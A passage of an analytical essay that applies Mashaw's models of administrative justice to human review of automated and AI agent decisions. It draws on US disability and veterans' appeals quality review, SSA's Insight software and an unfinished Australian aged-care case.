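# Which model of administrative justice should govern human review of AI agent decisions

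## Three ideas of administrative justice and the review designs they imply

Public bodies and companies use automated systems to decide or recommend who receives a benefit, which visa applications need a closer look and whose tax returns to investigate. These systems make mistakes, so the organisations that run them commonly promise that a person will check the results. But an official may open a file, see the system's answer and sign, and the signature doesn't show whether they would have noticed an error.

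Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's public employment services used an algorithm to sort job seekers into categories. Client advisers had formal authority to override it, but excessive workloads, poor training, unclear guidelines and organisational pressure often prevented them from doing so effectively (Simmons & Simmons, *EDPS Publishes Report on Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making*). The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, calls oversight "meaningful" only if it improves the quality of decisions and is not just a procedural formality (EDPS 2025).

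A rubber-stamp review approves outputs whether or not they are right. A meaningful review corrects wrong decisions more often than it makes right ones wrong, and is done by someone with the information, time and authority the job needs. Legal definitions vary, but *Meaningful human involvement*, from the British data protection regulator (the ICO), also rules out a "token gesture".

The problem now extends to AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks in many steps and act through tools, with little human direction between steps. A reviewer of a benefits algorithm judges one answer about one claimant, but an agent's supervisor may have to approve a payment or a deletion in the middle of a long job. The oversight models surveyed in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) all assume the first situation, in which a person receives a classifier's output.

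Administrative justice means the qualities of an official decision process that give people reason to accept its decisions. This definition is slightly reworded from one by Jerry Mashaw, a professor at Yale Law School, whose book *Bureaucratic Justice* (1983) also gave the field its best-known set of models.

### Mashaw's three models

Mashaw drew on the American disability benefits programme, particularly the writings of its critics, who wanted incompatible things. Halliday and Scott recount in *A Cultural Analysis of Administrative Justice* how he sorted their complaints into three models of a just process, which he called bureaucratic rationality, professional treatment and moral judgment.

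Under bureaucratic rationality, the legislature has already decided who deserves a benefit, and the agency must find the people who meet the conditions, accurately and at a reasonable cost, across an enormous number of claims. A junior official gathers information and applies detailed rules to it. Personal discretion counts as a defect because it may lead two officials to treat the same facts differently. A refused claimant should accept the result because the agency got the facts right, applied rules made by a legitimate body, and saved money for other purposes.

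Professional treatment is modelled on medicine, and its goal is to meet the needs of the person seeking help. A doctor or social worker makes the decision. According to Paul Daly's *Artificial Administration*, the norms of the profession govern both how the decision-maker collects information and how the law applies to it. Mashaw called the resulting conclusions "as much art as science", and they can be revised when the person's condition changes or a therapy fails. Claimants have reason to accept them because a qualified person, whose role is to serve them, attended to their particular situation. Unlike the first model, this one does not include accuracy among its norms.

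The moral judgment model comes from the courts. Some questions in a claim, such as whether a person behaved reasonably or deserves support, have no purely factual answer, so whoever decides them also decides which values prevail. An independent and impartial adjudicator makes that decision after hearing the claimant's evidence and reply to anything that counts against the claim. There is often no real opponent, but the procedure still treats the claimant as a person asserting a right. Claimants who lose have reason to accept the decision because they had a full and equal opportunity to win.

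Suppose a warehouse worker with a bad back applies for a disability pension. An examiner of the first kind compares the medical records with a list of qualifying conditions. A doctor of the second kind asks what would help, and may suggest rehabilitation before a pension. At a hearing of the third kind, the worker explains that the lighter jobs the agency has in mind do not exist within reach of home. Each procedure looks faulty by the standards of the others; the examiner, for example, would see the doctor's flexibility as inconsistency. Real agencies mix the three, but Mashaw expected one to dominate, since the logic of each "tends to drive the characteristics of the others from the field". He preferred bureaucratic rationality. Greenberg, a serving administrative law judge, attacked that preference in *Mashaw, Bureaucratic Justice* (1984).

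Automation also favours bureaucratic rationality. Once an agency has programmed a decision, the code fixes the possible outcomes, and Daly argues that this can move the decision out of professional treatment or moral judgment and into bureaucratic rationality. If so, human review may be the last stage at which the other two models can again shape the decision.

### From first decisions to review

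Mashaw's models describe how an agency should first decide a claim, so using them to design the review of decisions is an adaptation that needs some defence. In *Thinking about Administrative Justice* (2019), on the blog Administrative Law Matters, Daly borrows a division of the field into "getting it right" (the first decision), "putting it right" (the appeal or complaint) and "setting it right" (the improvement of later decisions). He finds Mashaw's models hard to improve on for first decisions, but concedes that they add little to the analysis of appeals and systemic correction.

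Others had already begun to address review, however. According to *Thought Styles on Administrative Justice Systems* (Arvind, Halliday and Stirton, 2024), Michael Adler, a socio-legal scholar at Edinburgh, attached a characteristic remedy to each model. *The Organization of Administrative Justice Systems* (Kagan, 2006) classifies first decisions and appeals on the same two scales, how formal the rules are and how much the affected person takes part. It also lists common kinds of review, including appeals to superiors, tribunals, courts and politicians, and top-down audits that sample decisions to find patterns and outliers. Three designs for human review of AI follow fairly naturally.

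| Model | Question about the claimant | Adler's remedy | Review design | What the reviewer examines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bureaucratic rationality | What are the true circumstances? | Internal administrative review | Accuracy-focused review | A sample of decisions, compared with a standard |
| Professional treatment | What does this person need? | Second opinion, or complaint to a professional body | Professional-judgment review | The individual case, with the system's output as one piece of evidence |
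| Moral judgment | What does this person deserve? | Appeal to a court or tribunal | Adversarial review | The case that a party makes against the decision |

Accuracy-focused review samples decisions, measures errors against a standard and corrects the system that made them. This departs a little from Adler, whose internal review reopens a single claim. A sampling audit suits the model better because the model is about the entire caseload, and the audit checks a selected share of decisions to estimate how often the whole set is wrong. The auditor never needs to meet a claimant. The weakness is that a person whose wrongly decided file falls outside the sample gets nothing until the agency repairs the system and goes back over old cases.

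In professional-judgment review, a trained person forms a view of the individual case and may depart from the system's output. This is like a second medical opinion, which is worth getting largely because the second doctor examines the patient. The design can go wrong when a reviewer sees only a risk score and the data that produced it, because the reviewer is then assessing the system's output, not the case itself.

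Adversarial review lets a party contest a decision before someone independent of the decision-maker. Its fullest form is merits review, an appeal in which a tribunal decides the case afresh rather than checking only whether the decision was lawful. Adversarial review depends on somebody objecting. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) warns against judging an objection process by the number of cases it receives, since people may not know the procedure or may fear that using it will count against them.

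Designers who turn these sketches into procedures must settle four matters that Mashaw, writing about first decisions, did not need to address. The first is how to select cases, since a random sample, a rule that sends every high-risk file to an official and a right of appeal will put different cases in front of a reviewer. The second is what information the reviewer gets. Without some evidence the system lacked or misread, the reviewer has little basis for disagreeing with it. The third is whether the reviewer can only change one outcome or can also halt the system. The fourth is how to extend a single correction to every other case with the same fault, since the software can repeat a decision after a tribunal overturns it.

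Review can follow the same model as the original decision or make up for what that model leaves out. Kagan's example of the second approach is the American disability programme, where officials first apply detailed rules to written records and a dissatisfied claimant can then appear in person, often with a lawyer. Citron (2008), by contrast, proposed that a carefully structured system of quality control could partly replace the adversarial safeguards that automation had made ineffective.

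There are good reasons to take her worry seriously. Daly observes that people can understand a rigid written policy and complain about it, but generally cannot do the same with a machine's reasoning. Courts face a related difficulty. In Canada, software approves the simpler temporary visa applications for eligibility and leaves the more complex ones to officers. In *Accountable Automated Decision-making* (2023), also on Administrative Law Matters, Daly suggests that officers who now see mostly difficult files may scrutinise them harder than before, and may even lean towards refusal. This is very hard to verify. A judge reviewing one refusal would have no evidence of it, because the court works from the information the officer had at the time.

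### Objections to the models

Adler thought three models were too few and added three more to account for the management reforms that reached public services after Mashaw wrote. In his managerial model, managers are free to run a service and answer for it through performance indicators and audits, and the remedy for failure is publicity. The consumerist model aims to satisfy users through published service standards, complaints and compensation. In the market model, people choose among providers, and their remedy is to leave or sue.

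Daly replies on Administrative Law Matters that these belong mostly to internal management and redress, and describe little of the interaction between an official and a claimant. Halliday and Scott give an example that supports this point, in which a hospital may survey its patients about their satisfaction while its doctors still decide by medical expertise. Daly accepts that markets are an exception, because a market replaces the official's decision with another method of allocation, but he regards markets as a separate subject from automation.

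The reply seems right about first decisions, but it has less force for review, where redress is what needs explaining. Arvind and colleagues read Adler as widening the question from decisions to whole systems. His managerial model describes a familiar practice in AI oversight, in which an organisation publishes an indicator to demonstrate the quality of its checking. But it adds no fourth way of finding out whether a given decision was wrong. Performance audits can count as accuracy-focused review, and a complaint that leads to an independent rehearing is adversarial review. Exit is of little use to someone who can get a disability benefit only from the state.

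In *Reimagining Administrative Justice* (2019), Margaret Doyle and Nick O'Brien object that all these models share "an essentially jurisprudential mentality", in which the decision-maker's task is to close a single case. They would put equality at the centre and have institutions investigate and learn from their failures instead of disposing quickly of individual grievances.

Daly, in *In Defence of Mashaw's Administrative Justice Models*, finds this criticism too harsh. Mashaw was interpreting the social security system as it existed in the 1970s and early 1980s, whereas Doyle and O'Brien argue for a system they would prefer, so some disagreement is to be expected. The models, especially professional treatment and moral judgment, also do not prevent officials from investigating or from revising their approach over time. Daly adds that reformers who discard every framework will have nothing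 to guide them.

The second reply is the one that matters for review, but it only partly succeeds, because the models allow learning across cases without providing for it. A reviewer who handles files one at a time can correct the same fault a hundred times without anyone noticing that it recurs. Accuracy-focused review is less open to this objection than the other two designs, although an audit against a standard that officials set from above is hardly the democratic institution Doyle and O'Brien have in mind. Adler doubts how widely their alternative could apply. In *A Post-Liberal Critique of Administrative Justice*, his review of a later book by O'Brien for Frontiers of Socio-Legal Studies, he called a similar approach somewhat utopian for areas such as social security and immigration, where time and money are always short. He would have started with what it takes to get first decisions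 right.

### Why an override rate cannot expose a rubber stamp

Whichever design an organisation picks, it has to find out whether its reviewers are checking the agent's decisions. They may not be, mainly because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. The psychologists Parasuraman and Manzey found this bias in experts as well as novices. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) reports that it resists training, and that people became less vigilant when automation was reliably right but recovered their vigilance when its reliability varied.

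An obvious test of human review is the override rate, the share of a system's outputs that reviewers change or reject. It is easy to compute from records that most organisations already keep, but hard to interpret, whether or not it is zero. A rate near zero can be a sign that reviewers aren't checking the work. *Adoption Telemetry* (2026), which deals with AI agents inside companies, points out that a team that approved work without examining it would score very well on ordinary usage measures, with many tasks completed and no overrides. But a careful reviewer of a faultless system would also override nothing.

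Suppose a system produces 1,000 yes-or-no outputs, of which 100 are wrong. An override reverses the output, so it corrects a wrong one but introduces an error if the output was right. Reviewer A overrides 50 outputs, of which 40 were wrong. Reviewer B overrides 50 at random, of which 5 will be wrong on average. Reviewer C overrides 200, of which 60 were wrong.

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B | Reviewer C |
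|---|---|---|---|
| Override rate | 5% | 5% | 20% |
| Wrong outputs corrected | 40 | 5 | 60 |
| Right outputs spoiled | 10 | 45 | 140 |
| Wrong outputs missed | 60 | 95 | 40 |
| Errors after review | 70 | 140 | 180 |

Without review, there would have been 100 errors. A reduces that number by 30, while B increases it by 40, even though they override outputs at the same rate. Despite making 50 overrides, B is also a rubber stamp in the strict sense, because B approves 95% of outputs whether they are right or wrong.

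The number of errors after review equals the number before, minus the corrections, plus the spoiled outputs. The override rate is the corrections plus the spoiled outputs, divided by the total number of outputs. The rate therefore depends on the sum of corrections and spoiled outputs, while the benefit of review depends on their difference. For this system, an override rate of 5% is compatible with anything from 50 remaining errors, if every override was justified, to 150, if none was.

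Signal detection theory, a standard tool in psychology, separates the two quantities that the override rate mixes together. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) applies it to human oversight, and *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which applies it to language models acting as overseers, explains both quantities. Sensitivity is how well an overseer tells flawed work from sound work, and the criterion is how much evidence of a problem the overseer requires before rejecting anything. Sensitivity is calculated from the shares of wrong and right outputs that a reviewer rejects. A rejects 40% of wrong outputs and about 1% of right ones, which gives a sensitivity of roughly 2 on the usual scale. B rejects 5% of each, so B's sensitivity is zero.

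Reviewer C rejects 60% of the wrong outputs and about 16% of the right ones, a sensitivity of roughly 1.3, so C can tell good work from bad. C still leaves the organisation worse off than B does, because right outputs outnumber wrong ones nine to one and even a modest rate of false alarms produces more wrongful rejections than corrections. C's overrides might be justified if a wrongful refusal does far more harm than a wrongful payment, but that would have to be argued. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* makes the same point about policy, that a high correction rate is not necessarily good oversight and that an organisation should read it together with reviews of actual cases. A high rate may just mean that the system is bad. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) advises against putting a system into production if it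 needs frequent intervention to work properly.

To tell A from B, someone has to establish which outputs were right. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends auditing a sample of the cases in which the reviewer agreed with the machine, which is where any missed errors would be. This is sound advice, but a small sample is weak evidence of a difference between the reviewers. The EDPS checklist gives 10% of decision logs as an example. For the 950 outputs each reviewer approved, that means 95 files, with about 6 errors among A's and 9 or 10 among B's, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The overrides are more informative, and each reviewer made only 50. An auditor who checked them all would find that 40 of A's and 5 of B's were justified.

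Seeded errors, known mistakes placed among real cases to test whether reviewers catch them, show more directly how many errors reviewers miss. If an auditor planted 50 that were about as hard to spot as the system's real mistakes, A should catch around 20 and B two or three. The checklist includes regular planted anomalies of this kind, and lists the error detection rate and override frequency as separate indicators. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) used the method on people supervising a programming agent on six tasks, some of which contained a silent or a blatant defect. It distinguishes how thorough people believed they were, what checking they visibly did, and whether they resolved the silent defect, and counts only the last as effective oversight.

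In another approach, reviewers record their own answer before they see the machine's. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of methods for measuring reliance on AI, describes this two-stage arrangement as standard in recent studies because it lets researchers count separately how often people followed bad advice and how often they rejected good advice.

All of these tests require a known correct answer. Under Mashaw's model of bureaucratic rationality, such an answer exists. The claimant's income was either above the limit or below it, so an auditor can plant a false figure in a file and see whether the reviewer catches it. It is much harder to plant a wrong judgment about what a patient needs or what a claimant deserves, because competent reviewers may disagree about whether it is wrong.

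## Quality review of disability and veterans' claims in the United States

American benefit agencies have long sampled and graded their own decisions, so their records show how accuracy-focused review works in practice. Most of these decisions depend on medical evidence and a person's capacity for work, which are harder to check than income.

### From application to appeal

The Social Security Administration (SSA) pays disability benefits to adults who cannot work. *Artificial Intelligence for Adjudication* (Glaze, Ho and colleagues, 2022) puts its spending at more than $200 billion in the 2020 fiscal year, for 18 million people. An examiner first refuses the claim if the claimant is still doing substantial paid work. The claimant must then have a severe impairment that will last at least a year or is likely to end in death. If the impairment matches one of roughly 200 listed conditions,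 the claimant qualifies. Otherwise, the examiner estimates the most the claimant can still do. The claimant then qualifies only if they can do neither any previous job nor, given their age, education and experience, any other work that exists in significant numbers in the national economy.

A state agency makes the first decision. A claimant who is refused can ask that agency to reconsider, and can then request a hearing before one of SSA's roughly 1,500 administrative law judges. The hearing is a merits review, in which the judge can accept new evidence and call medical and vocational experts. A claimant who loses there can appeal to SSA's Appeals Council and then to the federal courts, though most claims never reach court. Between 2008 and 2019, most people who appealed waited more than a year, and nearly 110,000 died before they had a final decision.

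Mashaw and several colleagues studied these hearings in the 1970s and found wide differences between judges, which seemed to come from subjective factors. The differences persist, and at Congress's prompting, the SSA Office of the Inspector General's *Administrative Law Judges with the Highest and Lowest Allowance Rates* (2025) again examined why some judges award benefits more often than others.

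More hearings will not necessarily produce more correct decisions if the outcome depends partly on who conducts the hearing. In *The Management Side of Due Process* (1974), Mashaw argued that appeals alone could not make a mass benefits programme accurate, fair and prompt, and that the agency had to manage the quality of its decisions. People do not appeal benefits they received by mistake, and a judge who reverses one refusal may not fix its cause. An audit can also cover decisions that nobody appeals, and managers can act on its findings.

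### Weighing a hearing against its cost

The Supreme Court faced a related choice in *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). George Eldridge had received disability benefits since June 1968. In March 1972 the state agency monitoring his condition sent him a questionnaire, and he answered that he had not improved, according to LexPlug's *Mathews v. Eldridge*. The agency stopped his benefits anyway. He could have a full hearing afterwards, but he argued that the Constitution entitled him to one before the payments ended. The Court had given welfare recipients that right six years earlier, in *Goldberg v. Kelly*.

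The Court ruled against Eldridge. It weighed how much the benefit mattered to the person losing it, the risk of wrongly ending it under existing procedures and the value of any extra safeguard, and the government's interest, including cost. Because disability benefits do not depend on need, it assumed that a delay would hurt the typical recipient less than it would a welfare recipient. It also considered medical questions more focused and less prone to error, according to the encyclopedia entry *Mathews v. Eldridge 424 U.S. 319 (1976)*.

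The Court did not write its test as a formula, but a simple one captures most of the reasoning. A safeguard is worth adding if

H × (p₀ − p₁) > C

where H is the harm that a wrongful termination does, p₀ is the present chance of one, p₁ is the chance with the safeguard in place, and C is the cost of the safeguard per case.

Suppose an agency is wrong in 8% of the cases in which it ends someone's benefits, and a prior hearing would halve that error rate at a cost of $600 per person. If a wrongful termination does $6,000 of harm to someone with other income, the hearing prevents an average of $240 of harm per case ($6,000 × 0.04), which is less than it costs. If the recipient has nothing else to live on and the harm is $20,000, the hearing prevents an average of $800 per case, which is more than it costs. The same rule can therefore require a prior hearing in *Goldberg* but not in *Eldridge*.

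Now suppose the agency audits 500 terminations at $600 each. Its staff find that 40 were wrong and trace 15 of those to the same misreading of a rule. Correcting the guidance costs another $200,000. If everyone follows the new guidance, it should prevent about 300 wrongful terminations among the next 10,000.

| | Hearing, recipient has other income | Hearing, recipient has no other income | Audit, recipient has other income |
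|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongful terminations prevented | 400 | 400 | 300 |
| Harm from each | $6,000 | $20,000 | $6,000 |
| Total harm avoided | $2.4 million | $8 million | $1.8 million |
| Cost | $6 million | $6 million | $0.5 million |

On these invented figures, the audit prevents three-quarters as many errors as the hearings at a twelfth of the cost, but only because 15 of the errors had a common cause. If the auditors had found 40 unrelated mistakes, the agency would have learned its error rate and corrected 40 files, but the next year's terminations would have been no more accurate.

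Mashaw, in *The Supreme Court's Due Process Calculus for Administrative Adjudication*, criticised the Court for attending to questions of technique and neglecting those of value. He argued that due process reflects several theories of what makes a procedure worth having, and that the Court should have considered them systematically. Under the formula, for example, a hearing that never changes a result has p₁ equal to p₀, so its value is zero, even if claimants care a great deal about having someone listen to them before they lose their income.

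The scholar who made this criticism later came to prefer bureaucratic rationality, and the two positions are compatible. One can think that a court should say openly which values a procedure serves and also that, in a programme with an enormous caseload, internal management will serve claimants better than more hearings. But the criticism also applies to audits, which don't hear the claimant at all.

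Automation may change the inputs to the test. Cary Coglianese and David Lehr applied it to machine learning in *Regulating by Robot* (2017). They reasoned that a person's interest in a benefit is the same whoever decides the claim, so the comparison depends on errors and costs, and a sufficiently accurate algorithm could satisfy the Constitution. *Adaptable Due Process*, however, points out that welfare agencies have cut off benefits using automated determinations that recipients struggle to challenge, while cuts to legal aid have left them unlikely to have a lawyer. If the later hearing protects people less than it used to, the case for an earlier safeguard is stronger.

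### An experiment at the Board of Veterans' Appeals

The Board of Veterans' Appeals decides appeals within the US Department of Veterans Affairs, most of them about disability compensation. A veteran who loses there can appeal to an independent court, the Court of Appeals for Veterans Claims. For years the Board also ran an internal quality review of randomly chosen cases. The random selection gave researchers a large natural experiment, which is unusual in public administration.

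In *Quality Review of Mass Adjudication*, Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues studied nearly 600,000 cases from 2003 to 2016. The Board randomly selected 5–10% of its judges' draft opinions and sent them to a team of full-time staff attorneys. An attorney who found a legal error wrote the judge a memorandum, so that the judge could correct the opinion before issuing it. The programme's official aims were to measure accuracy and to reduce the number of cases that the court sent back. Because the selection was random, the reviewed and unreviewed cases should have been alike in every other respect, and any later difference between them could be attributed to the review.

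Veterans appealed the reviewed decisions about as often as the unreviewed ones, and the court reversed them about as often. With so many cases, the estimates were precise, so a small sample cannot explain the result. *Due Process and Mass Adjudication*, a companion article by the same four researchers, including David Ames, a former chief of the office that ran the programme, concluded that the programme had failed by its own standards.

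The Board, however, reported 94% accuracy for 2018, and rates between 91% and 95% appeared in its annual reports and at congressional hearings. When veterans appealed decisions that the reviewers had found free of error, the court reversed or sent back three-quarters of them. Two of the researchers, Daniel Ho and David Marcus, compare these figures in *When the VA misrepresents performance, veterans suffer*, an article republished by the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research.

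The two rates differ sharply but do not strictly contradict each other. If reviewers pass 1,000 decisions, veterans appeal 80, and the court sends back 60, then three-quarters of the appeals have succeeded, but the court has found fault with only 6% of the decisions. Veterans and their lawyers presumably appeal the cases they think they can win. The other 920 decisions might all be sound, or might contain many errors that nobody contested, and an appeal rate doesn't show which.

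Ho and Marcus report a better comparison, in which internal reviewers and the court judged the same decisions. The reviewers identified defective reasoning at one-sixth of the court's rate, and the choice of cases cannot easily explain that difference. The difference does not show how many veterans the Board had wrongly refused, because a court may send back a badly reasoned decision that later proves to have had the right outcome. But the Board defined an error as something that would lead the court to reverse or return a case, and by that definition its reviewers missed most errors.

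The researchers argue that the Board used one programme for two incompatible jobs. Each error an attorney recorded let a judge correct an opinion, but also lowered the accuracy rate that the Board reported to Congress. Ho and colleagues concluded from internal records that the programme's failure was "likely by design". Ames and colleagues add that the Board used the programme to placate Congress with an appearance of accuracy.

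Heavy workloads made matters worse. With about 90 judges, the Board decided 52,661 cases in 2017 and 85,288 in 2018. Each judge had to decide 25 to 30 cases a week, and a typical file contained thousands of pages of exhibits. One judge told the researchers, "I could have integrity here or I could stay employed." A reviewing attorney who sends a judge a memorandum is asking the judge to reopen work that the production target creates an incentive to finish.

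The experiment compared reviewed cases with unreviewed ones from the same Board. If judges had learned from the memoranda and applied the lessons to all their later cases, both groups would have improved and the comparison would have missed it. The study therefore shows that review failed to improve the decisions that the attorneys examined, and is much weaker evidence about learning across the whole caseload. There is little sign that such learning took place, however. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, later found that the Board was still sampling drafts each month for types of error that the Board itself defined. GAO also found that the Board had not fully assessed the underlying causes of common errors, which makes them hard to correct at the source.

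### Software that checks draft decisions

Staff at SSA's appeals office had been recording why the Appeals Council and the courts sent cases back, and they used these data to build Insight, a program that checks written decisions for about 30 kinds of problem. It extracts the findings and reasons from the text, combines them with case records, and applies both fixed rules and machine learning. If a decision cites a regulation for claimants of a certain age, for example, Insight can check the claimant's recorded date of birth. Staff at the hearing offices can run it on a draft before a judge issues the decision, and analysts at the appeals office run it on decisions already issued.

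Insight checks a person's work but doesn't decide any part of a claim. Its interface includes a reminder that staff should treat an alert only as a starting point, and a person then decides whether the alert is right. Discussions of human oversight usually assume the reverse arrangement, in which a person checks the machine's work.

The SSA Office of the Inspector General's *The Social Security Administration's Use of Insight Software to Identify Potential Anomalies* (2019) reports that the appeals office studied about 50,000 cases from the first five months in which all its analysts could use Insight. Analysts who used it recorded an average of 0.9 errors per case, against 0.7 for those who didn't, and finished a case 4.7 days sooner. Senior adjudicators returned 12.6% of the users' cases because of quality problems, compared with 21.5% of the non-users' cases.

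These differences are encouraging, but analysts chose whether to use Insight, and did so 55–60% of the time. More careful analysts may have been keener to try it, or analysts may have saved it for cases that suited it. The Board's random selection, which produced a disappointing result, is better evidence than this comparison. A second internal study examined two types of Insight alert and found that more than 86% of the alerts were correct. That figure doesn't account for the problems Insight missed. One user told the Inspector General about a decision that contained several legal errors but in which Insight had flagged nothing.

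There was less evidence from the hearing offices. SSA required decision writers there to use Insight for decisions wholly in the claimant's favour, and hoped that the Appeals Council would then send back fewer cases. SSA counted how often staff ran the program and which alerts appeared, but did not compare the quality of decisions written with and without it. The Inspector General could not determine whether quality had improved or the number of returned cases had fallen. SSA replied that Insight could not guarantee fewer returned cases, because many other factors affect whether the Council returns a case. Glaze and colleagues, who are much more favourable to the project, agree that formal evaluation of its effect on accuracy has been limited.

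Insight also works mainly from the decision document and structured case data. It can detect that a judge has contradicted an earlier finding or skipped a required step. But if the judge misunderstood a doctor's report and then reasoned consistently from the misunderstanding, the text may show no sign of the error. Human reviewers who rely on the alerts could therefore become better at finding inconsistencies but not at finding people whom SSA wrongly refused.

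The Social Security Administration (2024) still listed Insight, decision-support software for hearings and appeals, in an inventory of its AI systems. In August 2026 the agency's *Request for Information (RFI)* (2026) invited advice on using AI and AI agents across its programmes, including on governance models that balance speed of deployment with accountability. The agency's current AI web page, *Super intelligence at Social Security*, links to a strategy, a compliance plan and a list of uses. Neither the request nor the page mentions Insight or gives an error rate for any system.

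Software like this could at least free auditors from relying on small samples. The Regulatory Review's *Improving the Quality of Mass Justice* (2022) suggests that agencies could continuously evaluate every decision, where staff would have had time for only a few. Agencies would still have to correct whatever caused the errors.

### Correcting the source of an error

SSA's appeals staff traced the causes of errors and found that nearly all were inadvertent. Adjudicators had developed shortcuts that usually, but not always, led to an acceptable result. To change these habits, the staff mapped the reasons for returned cases by office, wrote training material, reviewed individual judges' work and made hundreds of changes to the procedural manual. Even then, each adjudicator had to read the guidance, understand it and stop using a shortcut that saved time.

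If a program calculates claimants' ages wrongly and an auditor finds the error in one file, the same error probably affects every file with the same feature. Once a programmer corrects the code, the program treats all such claimants correctly, including those who would never have appealed. The agency can also search its records for past cases with that feature and reopen them. This is the main argument for directing human review at an automated system as a whole.

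Appeals do not reliably have this wider effect. Engstrom (2024), in *The Automated State*, says it is well known that individual challenges to benefits decisions do little to fix systemic problems. The Board of Veterans' Appeals, for example, decides every claim separately, even when many raise the same issue. Wagner (2025), in *Settling Skaar*, objects that veterans can have their claims handled together only after they reach the court, which may take years.

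In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), Aziz Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, examined the individual alternative, a legal right to have a human rather than a machine decide one's case. He considered whether overall accuracy, the person's interest in taking part and receiving reasons, the quality of the state's reasoning about individuals, or harm to others could justify such a right, and concluded that none supports a general one. He proposed instead a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", which courts could enforce. Calibration ordinarily means that predictions match results, so that if a model gives each person in a group a 30% chance of some outcome, about 30% of them experience it. One can only check this over many cases, so a claimant who relied on such a right would be questioning the system's performance.

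In *Algorithm vs. Algorithm* (2022), Coglianese and Alicia Lai argue that critics should not compare digital systems with an ideal official, because human judgment and the procedures groups use to reach decisions are also opaque and error-prone. In disability hearings, for example, a claimant cannot inspect the habits that make one judge more generous than another. This is a good argument against assuming that a human reviewer will improve decisions, but an agency still has to measure both human and algorithmic performance to find out whether a particular algorithm is better.

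In *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, Caputo (2026) describes how courts might supervise agencies on this basis. He wants a "scrutable" state, whose actions its overseers and the public can understand. An agency would keep a dossier on each AI system, recording its purpose, versions, evaluations and monitoring. An important enough change to the model would count as a change in the rule it applies and would require a new legal process. Courts would practise "deference to audit", asking whether the agency had tested its system against set standards of quality, fairness and accuracy. One evaluation can cover many decisions, so the cost of oversight would rise more slowly than the number of cases.

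The argument is strongest for ordinary software with an identifiable fault. A machine-learning model may have no single line of code to correct, and retraining it to handle one group of claimants properly can alter its answers for others. Caputo's rule about model changes is sensible because a repair needs its own audit. Some errors also have no shared cause. If a hospital failed to send one claimant's records, improving the system's code will not supply them, and somebody needs to look at the claimant's file.

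Uniformity spreads mistakes as well as corrections. Michigan's MiDAS system wrongly flagged thousands of unemployed people for benefits fraud and gave them only a few days to respond. A single official who kept making the same mistake would have needed years to do comparable damage. System-level correction is therefore useful only if the agency finds faults quickly, and the Board's experience shows that sampling alone won't ensure that it does.

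### Who defines the correct answer

Disability claims rarely have an answer as clear as a claimant's age. According to GAO's *Veterans' Benefits* (2002), the Department of Veterans Affairs accepted that equally competent adjudicators could often reach different decisions on the same evidence, but it did not systematically assess how much they differed. An audit that treats one of those decisions as correct will count the other as an error. Huq's proposal has the same problem. A lender can wait to see whether a borrower repays, but no later event shows whether a claimant was disabled in the legal sense, so a decision can only be compared with other people's decisions.

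The Social Security Administration (SSA) reviews the quality of disability decisions by measuring compliance. It instructs federal quality reviewers to compare a decision with the agency's regulations, rulings and operations manual, and with the documented facts. A separate instruction covers reviewers who substitute their own judgment for the original adjudicator's. For some medical deficiencies, SSA's *QR 04440.130 Medical Review in Quality Review (QR)* (2026) also requires reviewers to obtain the opinion of a medical or psychological contractor. Accuracy-focused review must therefore rely on some professional judgment when the question is medical.

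Even so, the standard needs regular adjustment. On November 27, 2026, SSA revised its instructions on the "probability of reversal", the likelihood that a decision would change. The agency wanted reviewers to apply the instructions more consistently and accurately, according to Newsroom America's *Social Security Administration Updates Program Policy Instructions on Dissolutions and Disability Reviews* (2026). Clarifying such a rule is good practice, but it can change the measured error rate without changing any claimant's result. Comparing the rates before and after such a change would require grading some of the same files under both versions.

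Compliance is a reasonable aim for an agency that must apply the law uniformly, but checking for it cannot reveal that the rule itself is wrong or that staff have translated it badly into software. For example, subject experts at the appeals office assembled the policy material behind Insight's alerts, but in 2019 SSA's policy office, which is responsible for consistency across the agency, had not reviewed the alerts. An auditor who used them to grade decisions would have repeated any mistakes in them.

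The Board had a different problem, because it could have used the court's decisions as an outside standard but still graded itself leniently. Caputo's proposal is therefore risky unless someone outside the agency sets the audit standard. If courts defer to favourable audits, the agency has another reason to want them, and the Board already had enough reason when the only benefit was an easier congressional hearing. Caputo's requirement of set standards helps if outsiders write them and can inspect the results. Ames and colleagues similarly recommend combining internal management, outside intervention and oversight by the people affected.

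Courts can supply part of that outside check. *Rethinking Judicial Review of High Volume Agency Adjudication* disputes influential studies that found court review of mass decisions was not worthwhile, and observes that federal judges can give a claim the kind of consideration that an overloaded agency cannot. Court rulings are also useful for testing an internal audit, as the Board study showed. But courts see only the cases that people bring, so an agency that wanted a fair estimate would also have to send an independent adjudicator a random sample of its decisions, including awards and other decisions that nobody had appealed. The adjudicator should decide each file without seeing the agency's answer or the auditor's grade.

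It would be better still to have two adjudicators decide each file separately, because the agency could then learn how often qualified people disagree. If they reached different results in 15% of cases, but the agency's own auditors agreed with its decisions 94% of the time, the auditors would most likely either have seen the agency's answer first or be passing any decision a reasonable person could have made. Either practice may be defensible, but the 94% would then measure how many decisions the auditors would accept.

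## Australian aged care after assessors lost the power to override

American benefit agencies check a sample of decisions after they are made. Australia's home care programme used to have an earlier check, because the trained assessor who interviewed an older person could reject the funding level an algorithm suggested. On 1 November 2025 the government removed that power for ongoing care at home, though assessors still do the interviews.

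Australia's Support at Home programme pays for services that help older people stay in their homes. The arrangement may spread, since the country's disability insurance scheme is also moving towards computer-guided tools for setting people's budgets, according to Healthed's *First Robodebt, now NDIS & aged care*.

### From the interview to the funding level

In October 2025 about 113,150 people were waiting for an assessment, and the average wait outside hospitals was 53.5 days, according to the Australian National Audit Office's *Aged Care Single Assessment System*. Assessors work for government-contracted organisations. They record the person's answers in the Integrated Assessment Tool (IAT), a digital questionnaire. When the answers warrant it, they also use one or more of 11 clinically validated tests, such as tests of memory or mobility.

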